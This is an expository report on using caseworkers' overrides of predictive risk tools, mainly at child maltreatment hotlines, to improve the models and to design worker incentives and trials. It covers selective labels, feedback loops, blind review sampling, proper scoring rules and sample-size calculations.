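An agency that answers its workers' reports will soon have a file of recorded disagreements, and its developers may want to use them to build the next version of the model. Each override is evidence that the tool erred, because an experienced person chose a different answer, but it isn't proof. The worker may have been mistaken, as most of the bail judges were, or may have accepted the score and overridden it anyway to spare an overloaded investigator.

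An override is weaker evidence that the tool was wrong if the worker also overrides many good recommendations. Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 high-score cases. A screener who overrides half of the wrong recommendations and 5 per cent of the right ones makes 140 overrides, of which 100 (71 per cent) are correct. A screener who catches as many errors but overrides 20 per cent of the right recommendations makes 260 overrides, of which only 38 per cent are correct. To tell these two screeners apart, the agency would have to know how their cases turned out, and it will never learn the outcome of many of them.

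### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a screener closes a report, no investigator visits the family. A judge is then unlikely to order the child's removal unless a later report leads to an investigation. The county therefore observes removals mainly among families it investigated. This selective labels problem also complicates research on bail. If a supervisor overrides a high-risk default and no removal follows, the child may have been safe, or may have been in danger that nobody investigated.

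De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) explain how this affects a model in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. The county wants $P(Y=1 \mid X)$, the probability that a child with records $X$ will be removed. A model trained only on investigated families estimates $P(Y=1 \mid X, D=1)$, where $D=1$ means that a screener chose to investigate.

The risk among investigated families can differ greatly from the risk among all families with the same records. Suppose 100 families have identical records. Screeners investigate 10 of them because callers described injuries, and judges remove children from 5. A model trained only on the investigated families, without the callers' descriptions, will estimate a 50 per cent risk for any family with these records. If the children in the other 90 families were all safe, the true figure is 5 per cent.

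Statisticians often correct a skewed sample by weighting it, so that an investigated family that had a one-in-four chance of an investigation counts four times. Weighting would not help in this example, because the reason for investigating is missing from the records. It also requires every kind of family to have some chance of an investigation, because if screeners close a certain kind of report every time, those reports have no outcomes to weight.

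Developers can instead narrow what they say the model predicts. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) discusses a tool for judging whether a foster child can safely go home. It recommends training such a tool only on children who did go home, so that it explicitly predicts what happens after a return. The tool would still have no training data on the kinds of children whom caseworkers never send home.

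### When a tool shapes its own evidence

Once an agency starts using a tool, the tool's recommendations affect which outcomes appear in the records. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes a loop in which decisions change the data that developers use to train or check later versions. This loop does not occur if developers add every case and its outcome to the data, regardless of the decision.

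The damage from this feedback loop depends on what the model predicts. If NaviHealth's case managers end nursing home stays on the predicted day to meet a target, the recorded stays will be about as long as the tool predicted. If the company then retrains the tool on those stays, the new version will learn to repeat the old one's predictions and will look extremely accurate.

At a child maltreatment hotline, a screener who follows a low-risk default and wrongly closes a report makes the score look right, because a removal is unlikely without an investigation. By contrast, if a screener follows a high-risk default despite disbelieving the score, and an investigator visits and finds nothing, the records show a false alarm that a retrained model can learn from. However, the visit adds to the family's history, which may raise its next score. The investigator may also find grounds for removal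 that would have gone unnoticed in a similar family that nobody visited.

An accurate prediction can look wrong if it prompts help that works. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the patient's blood pressure does not fall, and the model seems to have overestimated the risk. Similarly, a family that gets support after a high score may keep its child, and a screener who had argued for closing the report will seem to have been right.

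An agency therefore can't rely on a tool's accuracy after launch to judge whether the tool is working. According to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a model can stay accurate while its use harms people, and a drop in accuracy can be a sign that its use is helping them.

Retraining doesn't reliably solve the problem either. University of Michigan IHPI's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a Mount Sinai simulation in which retraining improved models at first but could then make them worse. *MLHOps* (2023), a review of machine learning in healthcare, also warns that retraining can amplify errors and increase false positives. Most of this evidence concerns hospitals, where many outcomes are known within days. Staff at a hotline whose model predicts removals over two years would take much longer to notice a problem.

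### A log that hides 170 errors

The feedback loop is most direct when developers train the model to match staff decisions. Developers are tempted to do this because they can get a decision the same day but must wait two years for the outcome.

Suppose a tool is wrong in 200 of 1,000 high-score cases. Workers notice 150 of these errors but, under pressure to agree, record only 30 overrides. The error rate calculated from the log would be 3 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent. If workers had recorded every error they noticed, it would be 15 per cent. Developers who treat every unchallenged recommendation as correct would add 170 errors to the training data as right answers, including 120 that workers had noticed.

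The log will also mislead developers when they compare the old tool with a replacement. If they score the new model against the log, it will appear to be wrong in the 170 cases where workers let an error stand, even if it gave the right answer in all 1,000.

| Answers used for the test | Old tool appears right | Flawless model appears right |
|---|---|---|
| Log with 30 overrides | 97% | 83% |
| Log with 150 overrides | 85% | 95% |
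| The truth | 80% | 100% |

With the first log, the developers would keep the old tool.

This example leaves out mistaken overrides. Suppose workers also wrongly reject 40 of the 800 good recommendations, and that pressure again stops them from recording four out of five disagreements. The log then contains 38 overrides, 30 of them correct, and the wrong answer for 178 cases. Full reporting would produce 190 overrides. The estimated error rate would then be 19 per cent, close to the true rate of 20 per cent, but only because the 40 mistaken overrides nearly cancel out the 50 errors that workers missed. The number of wrong answers in the training data would fall from 178 to 90.

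If workers wrongly reject 200 good recommendations, full reporting makes the data worse. The full log would contain 250 wrong answers and the pressured log 210, compared with 200 if developers ignored overrides. Full reporting would match ignoring overrides at 150 mistaken disagreements, the same as the number of correct ones. Using overrides as answers therefore improves the data only if workers who disagree are right more than half the time. This threshold assumes both kinds of wrong answer do equal harm. An agency that fears missed harms more should require workers to be right more often before it relabels a high-risk case as safe.

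### Learning from screeners who agree

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed filling some of the gaps in the outcome data with the screeners' own judgement. If nearly all screeners would close a certain kind of report, they are probably right to, so developers can record those cases as "no removal" instead of leaving them out. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) develops this into a fuller method:

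1. Train a model to predict what the screener decided, rather than what happened to the child. Every referral has a decision, so this model has no missing answers.
2. Find the referrals where that model is almost certain of the decision. The 2018 paper used those with less than a 5 per cent chance of an investigation.
3. Check that the certainty comes from agreement between screeners. Usually only one screener handles each referral, so nobody can count votes. The later method estimates how much the prediction would change if one screener's past decisions counted for slightly more or less. A prediction that depends mostly on one person's decisions is not evidence of agreement.
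4. Use the screeners' decision as the answer where they agree, and the observed outcome elsewhere.
5. Train the new model on this mixture.

The corrected model's predictions reflect both the likelihood of a removal and screeners' collective concerns. That may be an advantage, because screeners consider harms that never lead to a removal.

The 2018 paper tested the simpler version on Allegheny County data from 2010 to 2014, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The method made almost no difference to overall accuracy. The model rarely predicted with confidence that screeners would close a report, so the method added few cases, and a model trained on outcomes alone already gave those cases fairly low scores.

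De-Arteaga and colleagues then altered the data to represent screeners who investigate at the slightest suspicion, so that every report they closed was harmless. A model trained only on investigated families now did badly on the closed reports, but testing it only on investigated families did not reveal the problem.

The later work had better results. The *Management Science* version of *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* reports that combining outcomes with expert decisions predicted better than using either alone, both on the child welfare data and in simulations of a clinical setting.

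The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, but agreement can also come from shared misconceptions or biases, as the 2018 paper acknowledges. If every screener overreacts to a dirty house, the method will treat the overreaction as expertise.

Shared pressure would have the same effect. The Allegheny data came from before the county had a tool, so no default had influenced the decisions. If developers used decisions made under a strict agreement target, screeners would seem to agree about nearly every high score, and step 3 would not catch the problem because the pressure affects all of them. An agency that already has a tool should train the first model on provisional decisions that screeners recorded before seeing the score. Even those decisions may be influenced by the tool if screeners have learned to guess the score and follow it.

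*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) instead learns from differences between decision-makers. Suppose chance determines which screener takes a call, and one investigates 60 per cent of referrals while another investigates 40 per cent. The first screener's extra investigations show what happens in families whose reports the second would have closed. The bail researchers estimated misconduct among people in jail in a similar way. This approach provides no information about reports that every screener closes, which is where the consistency method is most useful. Pressure to agree with a tool weakens this approach too, because it makes screeners' decisions more alike.

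### Matching the repair to the disagreement

Many disagreements are useful even if nobody ever finds out whether the worker's decision was right. The repair depends on what the worker disputes.

| What the worker disputes | Repair | What the agency needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fact in the records | Correct the input | Evidence about that fact |
| The absence of a fact from the records | Add a variable | Past cases that include the fact |
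| What the tool predicts | Change the predicted outcome | A decision about the agency's aims |
| The tool's judgement on the same facts | Change the training answers, or leave such cases to people | Evidence that workers judge them better |
| Nothing on record, because the worker went along with the tool | Blind review of a random sample | Reviewers' time |

Disagreements caused by input errors are the easiest to use. If a jail record belongs to another man with the same name, developers can correct it whether or not the screener was right to close the report. They must also correct the stored copy of the data. For example, a model retrained on the false zeros from the Allegheny fault would overestimate the risk for families with no history.

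Developers should keep some original inputs even when later records differ, such as when staff later name a different perpetrator. Replacing the original entry would train the model on information that nobody has when the call comes in.

Adding a variable takes longer. If a county starts asking when each parent last saw the child, it will have to wait at least two years to learn whether the answers help predict removal within two years. Caseworkers' notes may already hold the information for past cases. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) used data on 2,000 cases to compare such notes with a questionnaire that caseworkers in Washington State filled in about the same families. When the notes described an unsafe home, the questionnaire recorded no such risk 31.5 per cent of the time. For economic hardship, the figure was 27 per cent.

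These figures don't show which source was right. The same caseworker completed both, possibly at different stages of the investigation. A caseworker could also record on the questionnaire that abuse had happened and explain in the notes that the mother had since made the child safe. A model that used only the questionnaire would miss that explanation.

The study also shows why developers should be careful about which of the workers' observations they add. One of the strongest predictors of a family's overall risk rating was the caseworker's score for the parent's "cooperation with agency". Each extra point of concern raised the odds of a higher-risk rating by about half. A parent who dislikes one caseworker could get a bad score for it, and the next caseworker would see the result as the computer's assessment. A variable such as the date of a parent's last visit is safer because somebody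 can check it.

Adding variables will not satisfy a worker who thinks the tool predicts the wrong thing. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out that Allegheny's developers wanted to assess a child's underlying risk before the county intervened, but the outcomes in the data occurred after it had intervened. Similarly, the Washington questionnaire was designed to assess long-term risk, but caseworkers were trying to establish whether abuse or neglect was happening now.

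Overrides can show an agency where a mismatch between the model's target and workers' concerns matters most. If workers repeatedly reject high scores for teenagers and the predictions of removal turn out to be accurate, retraining on more removals will only reinforce the model's predictions of an outcome the workers consider irrelevant. The agency might predict serious injury instead. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone investigated the family, so this would also reduce the selective labels problem, though not remove it, because an investigation may have prevented the injury.

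### How much weight an override deserves

When the worker and the tool have the same facts and still disagree, developers have to decide how much to trust the worker. Singh and colleagues propose a system for doing this with clinicians. It would learn which recommendations are good and, at the same time, how capable each clinician is of judging or carrying out each kind.

The researchers describe 50 doctors, 35 of whom reject a recommendation to start a heart drug because they are unsure of their own skill. If the system treated each rejection as evidence against the drug, it would stop recommending a treatment that patients need. The researchers call this "suppression bias". They would use those rejections to update the estimate of the doctors' skill, not to change the recommendation. They also point out that agreement can be nearly worthless as evidence when it comes from a clinician who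 accepts 95 per cent of recommendations without much thought.

In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers an alternative to the recommendation is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

where $\Delta$ is how much better the alternative really is, and $\kappa$ is the clinician's skill from 0 to 1. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely the clinician's choices follow the true difference.

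For example, let $\beta_0 = 0.5$ and $\beta_1 = 2.5$, and suppose the alternative is always either one unit better or one unit worse. The most skilled clinician chooses the alternative 95 per cent of the time when it is better and 5 per cent when it is worse. For the least skilled, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent. If the tool is wrong in 20 per cent of cases, an override by the most skilled clinician raises the probability that the tool is wrong in that case to 83 per cent, and an override by the least skilled raises it only to 29 per cent.

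This model would be unreliable if caseworkers felt pressure to agree with the tool, because $\kappa$ measures only skill. If a skilled screener followed bad recommendations to keep their override count down, the model would count that as expert endorsement. The formula would need another term for how much a worker stands to lose by disagreeing, and the agency would have to estimate it from something other than the log, such as confidential interviews.

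Using skill estimates also carries a risk for workers. Clinicians do not label which of their overrides reflect a lack of skill, so the system has to infer this from patterns. A manager who dislikes dissent could use the same inference to dismiss a persistent critic as incompetent. The proposal also requires outcome data after both accepted and rejected recommendations, such as a patient's blood pressure 30 days later. A hotline has no equivalent measurement for a family whose report it closed.

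### Letting the tool pass cases to people

Developers can also use past disagreements to decide which cases the tool should leave to staff. In research on "learning to defer", a system either makes a prediction or hands the case to a person. It hands the case over when the person's expected advantage in accuracy justifies the time they would spend. At a hotline, the tool could defer by showing no default. This would suit cases such as custody disputes, where screeners may regularly be more accurate than the model even if nobody can turn their knowledge into a variable.

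*Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) explains that the usual approach needs training data that includes the inputs, the expert's prediction and the true answer for each case. Hotlines have the first two if screeners record their views before seeing the score. The true answer is often missing. When the county closes a report, for example, nobody can say whether the screener or the model was more accurate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova noted in 2018 that these missing answers prevent developers from applying the approach directly.

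Recent papers have made learning to defer more practical in other ways. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method that needs only a few past decisions from each expert. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts whose skill and availability vary. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting closer to a busy screening unit, where cases wait in a queue for a limited number of experts and the system learns the true answer only for cases that an expert has dealt with.

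But these experiments are very different from work at a hotline. The 2025 paper used ten artificial experts, each always right about some categories and always wrong about the rest. One experiment in the paper on varying experts used people's labels for small photographs, with extra errors added. Researchers can look up the correct label for a photograph, but they may still be uncertain years later whether a family needed an investigation.

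Pressure to agree with the tool could also lead such a system to stop using workers' judgment. In the 1,000-case example, the tool alone makes 200 errors. Workers who record 30 correct overrides reduce that to 170, so they seem to improve accuracy by only 3 percentage points. If they acted on every error they noticed, the improvement would be 15 points. Suppose the agency considers a worker's time worthwhile only if it improves accuracy by at least 5 points. A system trained on the pressured decisions would stop passing these cases to workers, because they had been too afraid to correct many of the errors they noticed.

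### Blind reviews of a random sample

To learn from disagreements that workers never recorded, an agency needs opinions from people who haven't seen the score. Seeing a model's answer first affects even experts. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), 18 clinicians did a labelling task with a model's suggestions, with a weakened version of them, or with none. Clinicians who had suggestions caught many of the model's errors but took less initiative. The paper warns that developers could create a feedback loop if they used those labels to update the model.

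Agencies should also select cases for review at random. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated alerts that tell doctors not to order a laboratory test when a model is confident of the result. If doctors always followed the alerts, nobody would find out whether those predictions were right. In practice, doctors would ignore some alerts, but the patients they tested anyway would probably differ from the rest in ways the records don't show. The paper proposes using a random number to help determine which results developers see. Overrides have the same weakness, because the cases workers choose to dispute are not a representative sample of the tool's errors.

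Suppose the agency draws 100 of the 1,000 high-score cases at random and removes the score and the final decision from each file. Two experienced screeners from another county then independently record what they would have done. About 20 of the recommendations are likely to be wrong, and each reviewer might catch 15 of those. An error rate of 15 in 100 has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 23 per cent, which shows that the log's 3 per cent is far too low.

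The overlap between the reviewers gives a rough idea of how many errors they both missed. If they agree on 11 of the errors, the second reviewer found 11 of the first one's 15, or 73 per cent. Assuming that the second reviewer also found 73 per cent of all the errors, their own 15 implies a total of about 20:

$$\frac{15 \times 15}{11} \approx 20$$

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the reviewers find errors independently and raise no false alarms. Some errors are more obvious than others, so the reviewers will tend to find the same ones, and the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Neither reviewer will find an error that depends on something missing from the file, such as a caller's tone.

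A hundred reviewed cases are enough to compare two models roughly, but too few to train a model that uses hundreds of variables. If developers test the old tool and the flawless replacement against one reviewer's answers, the old tool will appear right in 85 of the 100 cases and the replacement in 95. The agency should therefore use these cases only for testing.

Reading files is less useful for low scores, because a file is unlikely to mention a danger that nobody looked for. The agency could switch off the screen-out default for a random tenth of low-scoring referrals. Staff would probably investigate a few more of these families and find some children whose risk the model had underestimated. The agency could also compare later injuries treated in hospital between low-scoring referrals with and without the default. This comparison would include families the agency did not investigate.

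## Changing the incentives and testing the change

Blind reviews can show how often a tool errs and how well workers judge when to disagree with it. An agency that stops appraising workers on how often they agree with the tool will need a measure like this, because it still has to appraise them, and whatever it measures instead will change how they work.

### Five ways to judge a worker

| What managers reward | How a worker can look good without deciding better |
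|---|---|
| Many overrides | Override cases where the decision hardly matters |
| Agreement with the tool | Follow recommendations they think wrong, or adjust the inputs until the tool agrees |
| Good outcomes | Favour easy cases, or choose the decision that leaves no outcome to observe |
| Well-argued reasons | Learn the phrases reviewers like, and override only when the case makes a good story |
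| Accurate probabilities | Always state the average |

Rewarding overrides seems an obvious way to get more of them. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 180 people online identified distorted photographs while seeing an AI's suggestion. They could accept each suggestion or open a second screen and choose an answer themselves. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence for every correct answer, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had reached it through the second screen.

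The bonus cut the share of suggestions that people accepted outright from 51 to 13 per cent, but accuracy fell slightly, from 64.3 to 63.2 per cent. People opened the second screen and then entered the AI's own answer 45 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent of the time without it. Some had presumably looked and agreed, but others admitted they did it for the money.

A third group could earn a larger bonus, but only on photographs where the AI had low confidence. Their overall accuracy rose to 65.3 per cent. On the photographs that people usually judge better than the AI, it was 57.3 per cent, compared with 49.9 per cent without a bonus. They also found the work more demanding and got through fewer photographs. Rewarding people on doubtful cases therefore seems better than rewarding every departure from the AI's answer. But even the untargeted bonus was paid only for correct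 answers, which the researchers could look up. An agency that paid for overrides without knowing which were correct would probably get many more needless ones.

Agreement rates can distort decisions in either direction. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations. A personnel specialist's ratings helped decide which 30 per cent would get a second job at double the pay. All the freelancers knew that the specialist had been told to rate them on expected accuracy. Some also knew that the specialist would see how often they switched to the AI's answer. These freelancers switched less often than the others (26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent) and were less accurate (76.4 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent).

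They seem to have feared that switching would make them look unsure of their judgement. The fear was reasonable, because when Almog had freelancers rate one another, the raters penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, although their pay depended only on the other person's accuracy. Allegheny's screeners felt the opposite pressure, because they thought the people watching them wanted agreement. A visible agreement rate may push workers towards whatever they think the observer favours, and telling them that only accuracy counts did not prevent this.

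Judging workers by outcomes has already gone wrong in Fribourg, where caseworkers gave extra meetings to the jobseekers with the most favourable predictions. Screeners judged this way can prevent harm after closed reports by investigating everyone, or avoid needless investigations by closing nearly every report. Written reasons are harder to fake if a reviewer checks the facts in them, but a screener who writes well will still do better than an equally good one who doesn't.

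Kawakami and colleagues want agencies to design quality measures with their workers, and expect workers to be more willing to learn from measures they find meaningful. They also recommend feedback on how the worker and the tool reached a decision, as well as on how it turned out. An agency could start by asking a few screeners how they would score well on a draft measure without making better decisions. If they quickly find a way, their colleagues will too. Workers may also prefer a measure that is easy to satisfy, so people from outside the office, including some who can speak for families, should help choose it.

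### A score that rewards honesty

Asking a worker for a probability gives an agency more information than asking whether they agree with the tool. It also lets the agency score answers so that the worker does best by being honest.

Suppose a screener states a probability $p$ that the tool's recommendation is wrong. Let $y$ be 1 if it proves to be wrong and 0 if it proves to be right. The score is

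$$S = 1 - (y - p)^2$$

A screener who really believes the probability is 0.7 could write any number on the form. These are the results:

| Probability stated | Score if the recommendation is wrong | Score if it is right | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

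The expected score gives the second column a weight of 0.7 and the third a weight of 0.3. It is highest when the screener writes 0.7. This holds for any belief $b$, because the expected score works out as

$$1 - b(1-b) - (p-b)^2$$

The screener controls only the last term, a penalty equal to the square of the difference between what they write and what they believe. The penalty is zero only when the two are equal.

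Squaring the distance between $y$ and $p$ removes the incentive to exaggerate. If the score were 1 minus the plain distance, the same screener would expect a score of 0.58 for writing 0.7 and 0.70 for writing 1.0.

This rule has no built-in preference for agreeing or disagreeing with the tool, but its incentive to report honestly weakens if anything else depends on the number. A screener who writes 0.9 and then lets a low-risk default stand has recorded a belief that the county was making a mistake, which could look terrible if the child is later hurt. A screener who wanted an override would also exaggerate if any number above 0.8 automatically produced one. The agency should keep these probabilities out of the case decision and away from managers, and give them the same protection from blame as a reasoned override.

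### Rare harms and missing outcomes

Scoring works less well in casework than on paper. Suppose the agency asks screeners to estimate the probability of a serious harm that follows 2 per cent of reports. A screener who writes 0.02 every time, without reading anything, will score 0.9804 on average. A more skilled screener can identify the tenth of reports where the risk is 11 per cent, and knows that the risk in the rest is 1 per cent. This knowledge is useful, but it raises the average score only to 0.9813. The agency would need to know the outcomes of about 3,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of telling the two screeners apart.

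The agency also won't know many of the outcomes. If the outcome is removal from home and the agency counts every closed report as "no removal", a screener can write 0, close the report and get a nearly perfect score. If the agency scores only the investigated reports, the screener can write anything for the others without affecting their score.

Reviewers who haven't seen the score can supply an answer for each case instead. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) dealt with a similar problem in chest X-rays, since most of the conditions it studied have no definitive test. Five specialists read all 324 cases, and the researchers counted a condition as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above one half. This avoided selective labels because the specialists assessed every patient, regardless of what anyone had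 decided about treatment. The researchers call the result a diagnostic standard rather than the truth.

A hotline could send a random sample of referrals to three experienced screeners elsewhere and set $y$ to 1 if at least two would reject the tool's recommendation. Reviewers will reject recommendations much more often than children come to serious harm, so the hotline will learn more about the worker's judgement from each case.

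The drawback is that screeners now score best by predicting the reviewers' judgment. A screener who heard fear in a caller's voice may be right to write 0.9, but will lose points if the reviewers have only a typed summary. Giving reviewers the recording of the call, where the law allows, would reduce this problem.

Employment services have an easier task, because they can eventually see how long nearly everyone was out of work. Arni and Körtner report that Fribourg's caseworkers underestimated the length of unemployment by 82 days on average, and the model by 65. Caseworkers could learn from seeing their own average error, although a caseworker's help also affects how soon a person finds work.

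A few dozen reviewed cases a year are enough for private feedback, but too few to rank workers fairly or set their pay. A screener might learn, for instance, that reviewers rejected five of the ten recommendations the screener had been about 80 per cent sure were wrong.

### Experiments with pay and scrutiny

Paying professionals for accuracy may make little difference. Agarwal and colleagues had 227 radiologists state probabilities for each X-ray, with and without AI predictions, and randomly offered some of them a chance at a $120 bonus. Under a version of the rule above, a computer drew a random number, and the radiologist won the bonus if that number was larger than their average squared error. Smaller errors gave a better chance of the same prize, so even radiologists who disliked risk did best by reporting their true estimates. The bonus made no significant difference to the results.

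The radiologists may already have been trying their best, since they did about as well as the doctors who had first read the X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. A bonus is unlikely to correct these mistakes, because people don't know they are making them.

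Scrutiny has not worked better among professionals. Angelova and colleagues found that, before elections, judges followed more recommendations to detain, but misconduct by defendants changed little.

Experiments with members of the public give conflicting results on pay. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) found that almost 1,500 people doing a price estimation task relied on an algorithm more when their pay depended on performance than when it was fixed. But *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that money made people more willing to override AI advice, and more accurate when they had it. Perhaps people in both experiments were trying harder to find the right answer, and the advice was more useful in one than the other. If so, an agency that pays for accuracy can't assume that caseworkers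 will disagree with the tool more often.

Even with the money in the second experiment, people with advice were less ready to admit ignorance than they had been without it. This is another reason to ask workers for a first view before they see the score, and to let them answer "unsure".

No field trial has yet tested a change in what caseworkers gain or lose by overriding a tool. Arni and Körtner randomised whether caseworkers saw a prediction but did not change their incentives. The case for changing those incentives therefore rests on interviews, studies of judges and experiments with other kinds of work. With some planning, an agency that changes a rule can find out whether the change worked.

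### Changing one rule at a time

The agency should first address the most common reason for dropping a disagreement, as found in its audit of recorded views. If screeners mostly mention the monthly report on overrides, the agency should stop the report and leave the form unchanged. If it also shortens the form that week, it won't know which change mattered and may later reverse the wrong one.

The agency can choose by lottery which teams get the new rule first, and give it to the others six months later. Without the waiting teams as a comparison, the agency couldn't tell whether a rise in overrides came from the rule or from a new school term, a new supervisor or a new version of the model. During those six months, the agency should either leave the model unchanged or update it for every team on the same day.

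It makes sense to change the rule for whole teams because screeners talk to each other and share supervisors. A screener who is free to override on Monday but watched on Tuesday will probably be cautious on both days. Trials of the tools have a similar problem. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* considers judges who respond more to a tool when they see its recommendations in a larger share of their cases. In that case, results from a mixed caseload may be a poor guide to what happens when every case follows the same rule.

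Both groups of teams need the same amount of observation. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) found that telling people a researcher would review their use of AI lowered that use by 6.9 percentage points, from 79 per cent, even though the review did not affect their pay. If the agency interviewed only the teams with the new rule, it could mistake the effect of the interviews for the effect of the rule.

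The agency should write down its main measures before the trial starts, so that nobody can pick the most flattering one afterwards. The radiologists' trial did this in its public registration, Agarwal's *Human Experts and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which lists errors in the stated probabilities and incorrect treatment recommendations as the primary outcomes.

Any extra forms should be short. In Fribourg, caseworkers largely refused to fill in the experiment's questionnaire until supervisors made it almost compulsory. Arni and Körtner had both a first and a later estimate for only 37 per cent of jobseekers.

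### How many cases the trial needs

Suppose the override rate is 3 per cent and the agency wants to be able to detect a rise to 6 per cent. The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of that size (the trial's power), with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cases needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.03 \times 0.97 + 0.06 \times 0.94\,]}{(0.06 - 0.03)^2} \approx 750$$

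These must be cases in which the tool made a recommendation. A hotline may need several times as many referrals to collect them.

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases handled by one team resemble each other because the same supervisor approves the overrides. The intra-team correlation measures this resemblance, from 0 if teams make no difference to 1 if every case in a team goes the same way. With $m$ cases per team and a correlation of $\rho$, the trial needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many cases. For teams of 50 cases and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is $1 + 49 \times 0.02 = 1.98$, so each group needs about 1,500 cases, or 30 teams. With a correlation of 0.05, each group would need about 2,600 cases, or 52 teams. The agency can estimate the correlation from its old logs before it commits to the trial.

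Waiting longer to collect more cases from a few teams has limited benefit. If the correlation between cases in the same team is 0.02, a team can never contribute more information than 50 independent cases would, however many it handles. With fewer than 15 teams in each group, no number of cases would be enough.

Few agencies have 60 teams. Several counties could run the trial together, or a smaller agency could measure the share of disagreements that lead to an override, which is more informative than the override rate. In County A, screeners still believed that 34 of 400 recommendations were wrong when they made their decisions, and they overrode 12 of the 34. If they had overridden 24, the override rate would have risen from 3 to 6 per cent, but the share of disagreements that led to an override would have risen from 35 to 71 per cent. Detecting the larger increase takes only about 30 disagreements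 in each group, before adjusting for similarities within teams.

County A could therefore learn something by repeating its audit after a change. But with one office and no comparison group, it could not rule out other causes of any difference between the audits, and missing answers from screeners who did not respond to the interviewer could still skew the result.

### When to stop or reverse the change

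More overrides would show that workers have changed their behavior, but the agency also needs to know whether their decisions have improved. It should agree on limits for the other measures before the trial starts.

| Measure | How to collect it | Result that should stop or reverse the change |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded disagreement | Compare overrides with the views workers recorded before seeing the score | Many new overrides where the worker first agreed with the tool and has no new fact to offer |
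| Accuracy | Blind review of overrides and agreements from both groups | The extra overrides are right less often than the agency requires |
| Time | Minutes per referral, and how long urgent reports wait | Urgent reports wait longer than the agreed limit |
| Disparities | Override rates for similar families of different races | The gap widens past the agreed limit, and reviewers find no good reason in the files |
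| Model corrections | Faults that workers reported, and how many the agency fixed | None, since a lack of fixes is a reason to repair the feedback channel |

The accuracy test should apply to the extra overrides made under the new rule, because the average for all overrides can hide how inaccurate the extra ones are. Suppose each group has 1,500 cases. Teams under the old rule make 45 overrides, and reviewers think 36 of them (80 per cent) were right. Teams under the new rule make 90, and reviewers think 60 of them (67 per cent) were right. The new rule has therefore added 45 overrides, of which 24 were right and 21 were wrong. If all the overrides were screen-outs, and the agency considers a wrong one four times as bad as a right one is good, the old overrides broke even ($36 - 4 \times 9 = 0$) and the extra ones produced a net loss of 60 ($24 - 4 \times 21 = -60$).

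Chance could move that figure by about 50 in either direction, and by more after accounting for similarities within teams. A loss of 60 is therefore a reason to pause and review more cases before extending the rule to other teams. The figures for racial disparities will be even less certain, because each group will account for only some of the 90 overrides. Waiting for statistical proof could take years, so the agency may have to treat a widening gap as a warning and read the files.

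Someone outside the hotline's management should check the results on dates fixed in advance, such as after two and four months. If managers look every week and cancel the change at the first bad number, they will probably cancel a harmless one.

If a child comes to harm during the trial after a worker overrides the tool, the agency should investigate at once. It should pause the new rule if the rule contributed to the harm, for example because a shorter form let a screener skip a check. But the agency should not end the trial automatically, because children also came to harm under the old rule and screeners would conclude that overriding is as dangerous as they had feared. If experienced reviewers who don't know the outcome would also have closed the report, the trial should continue.
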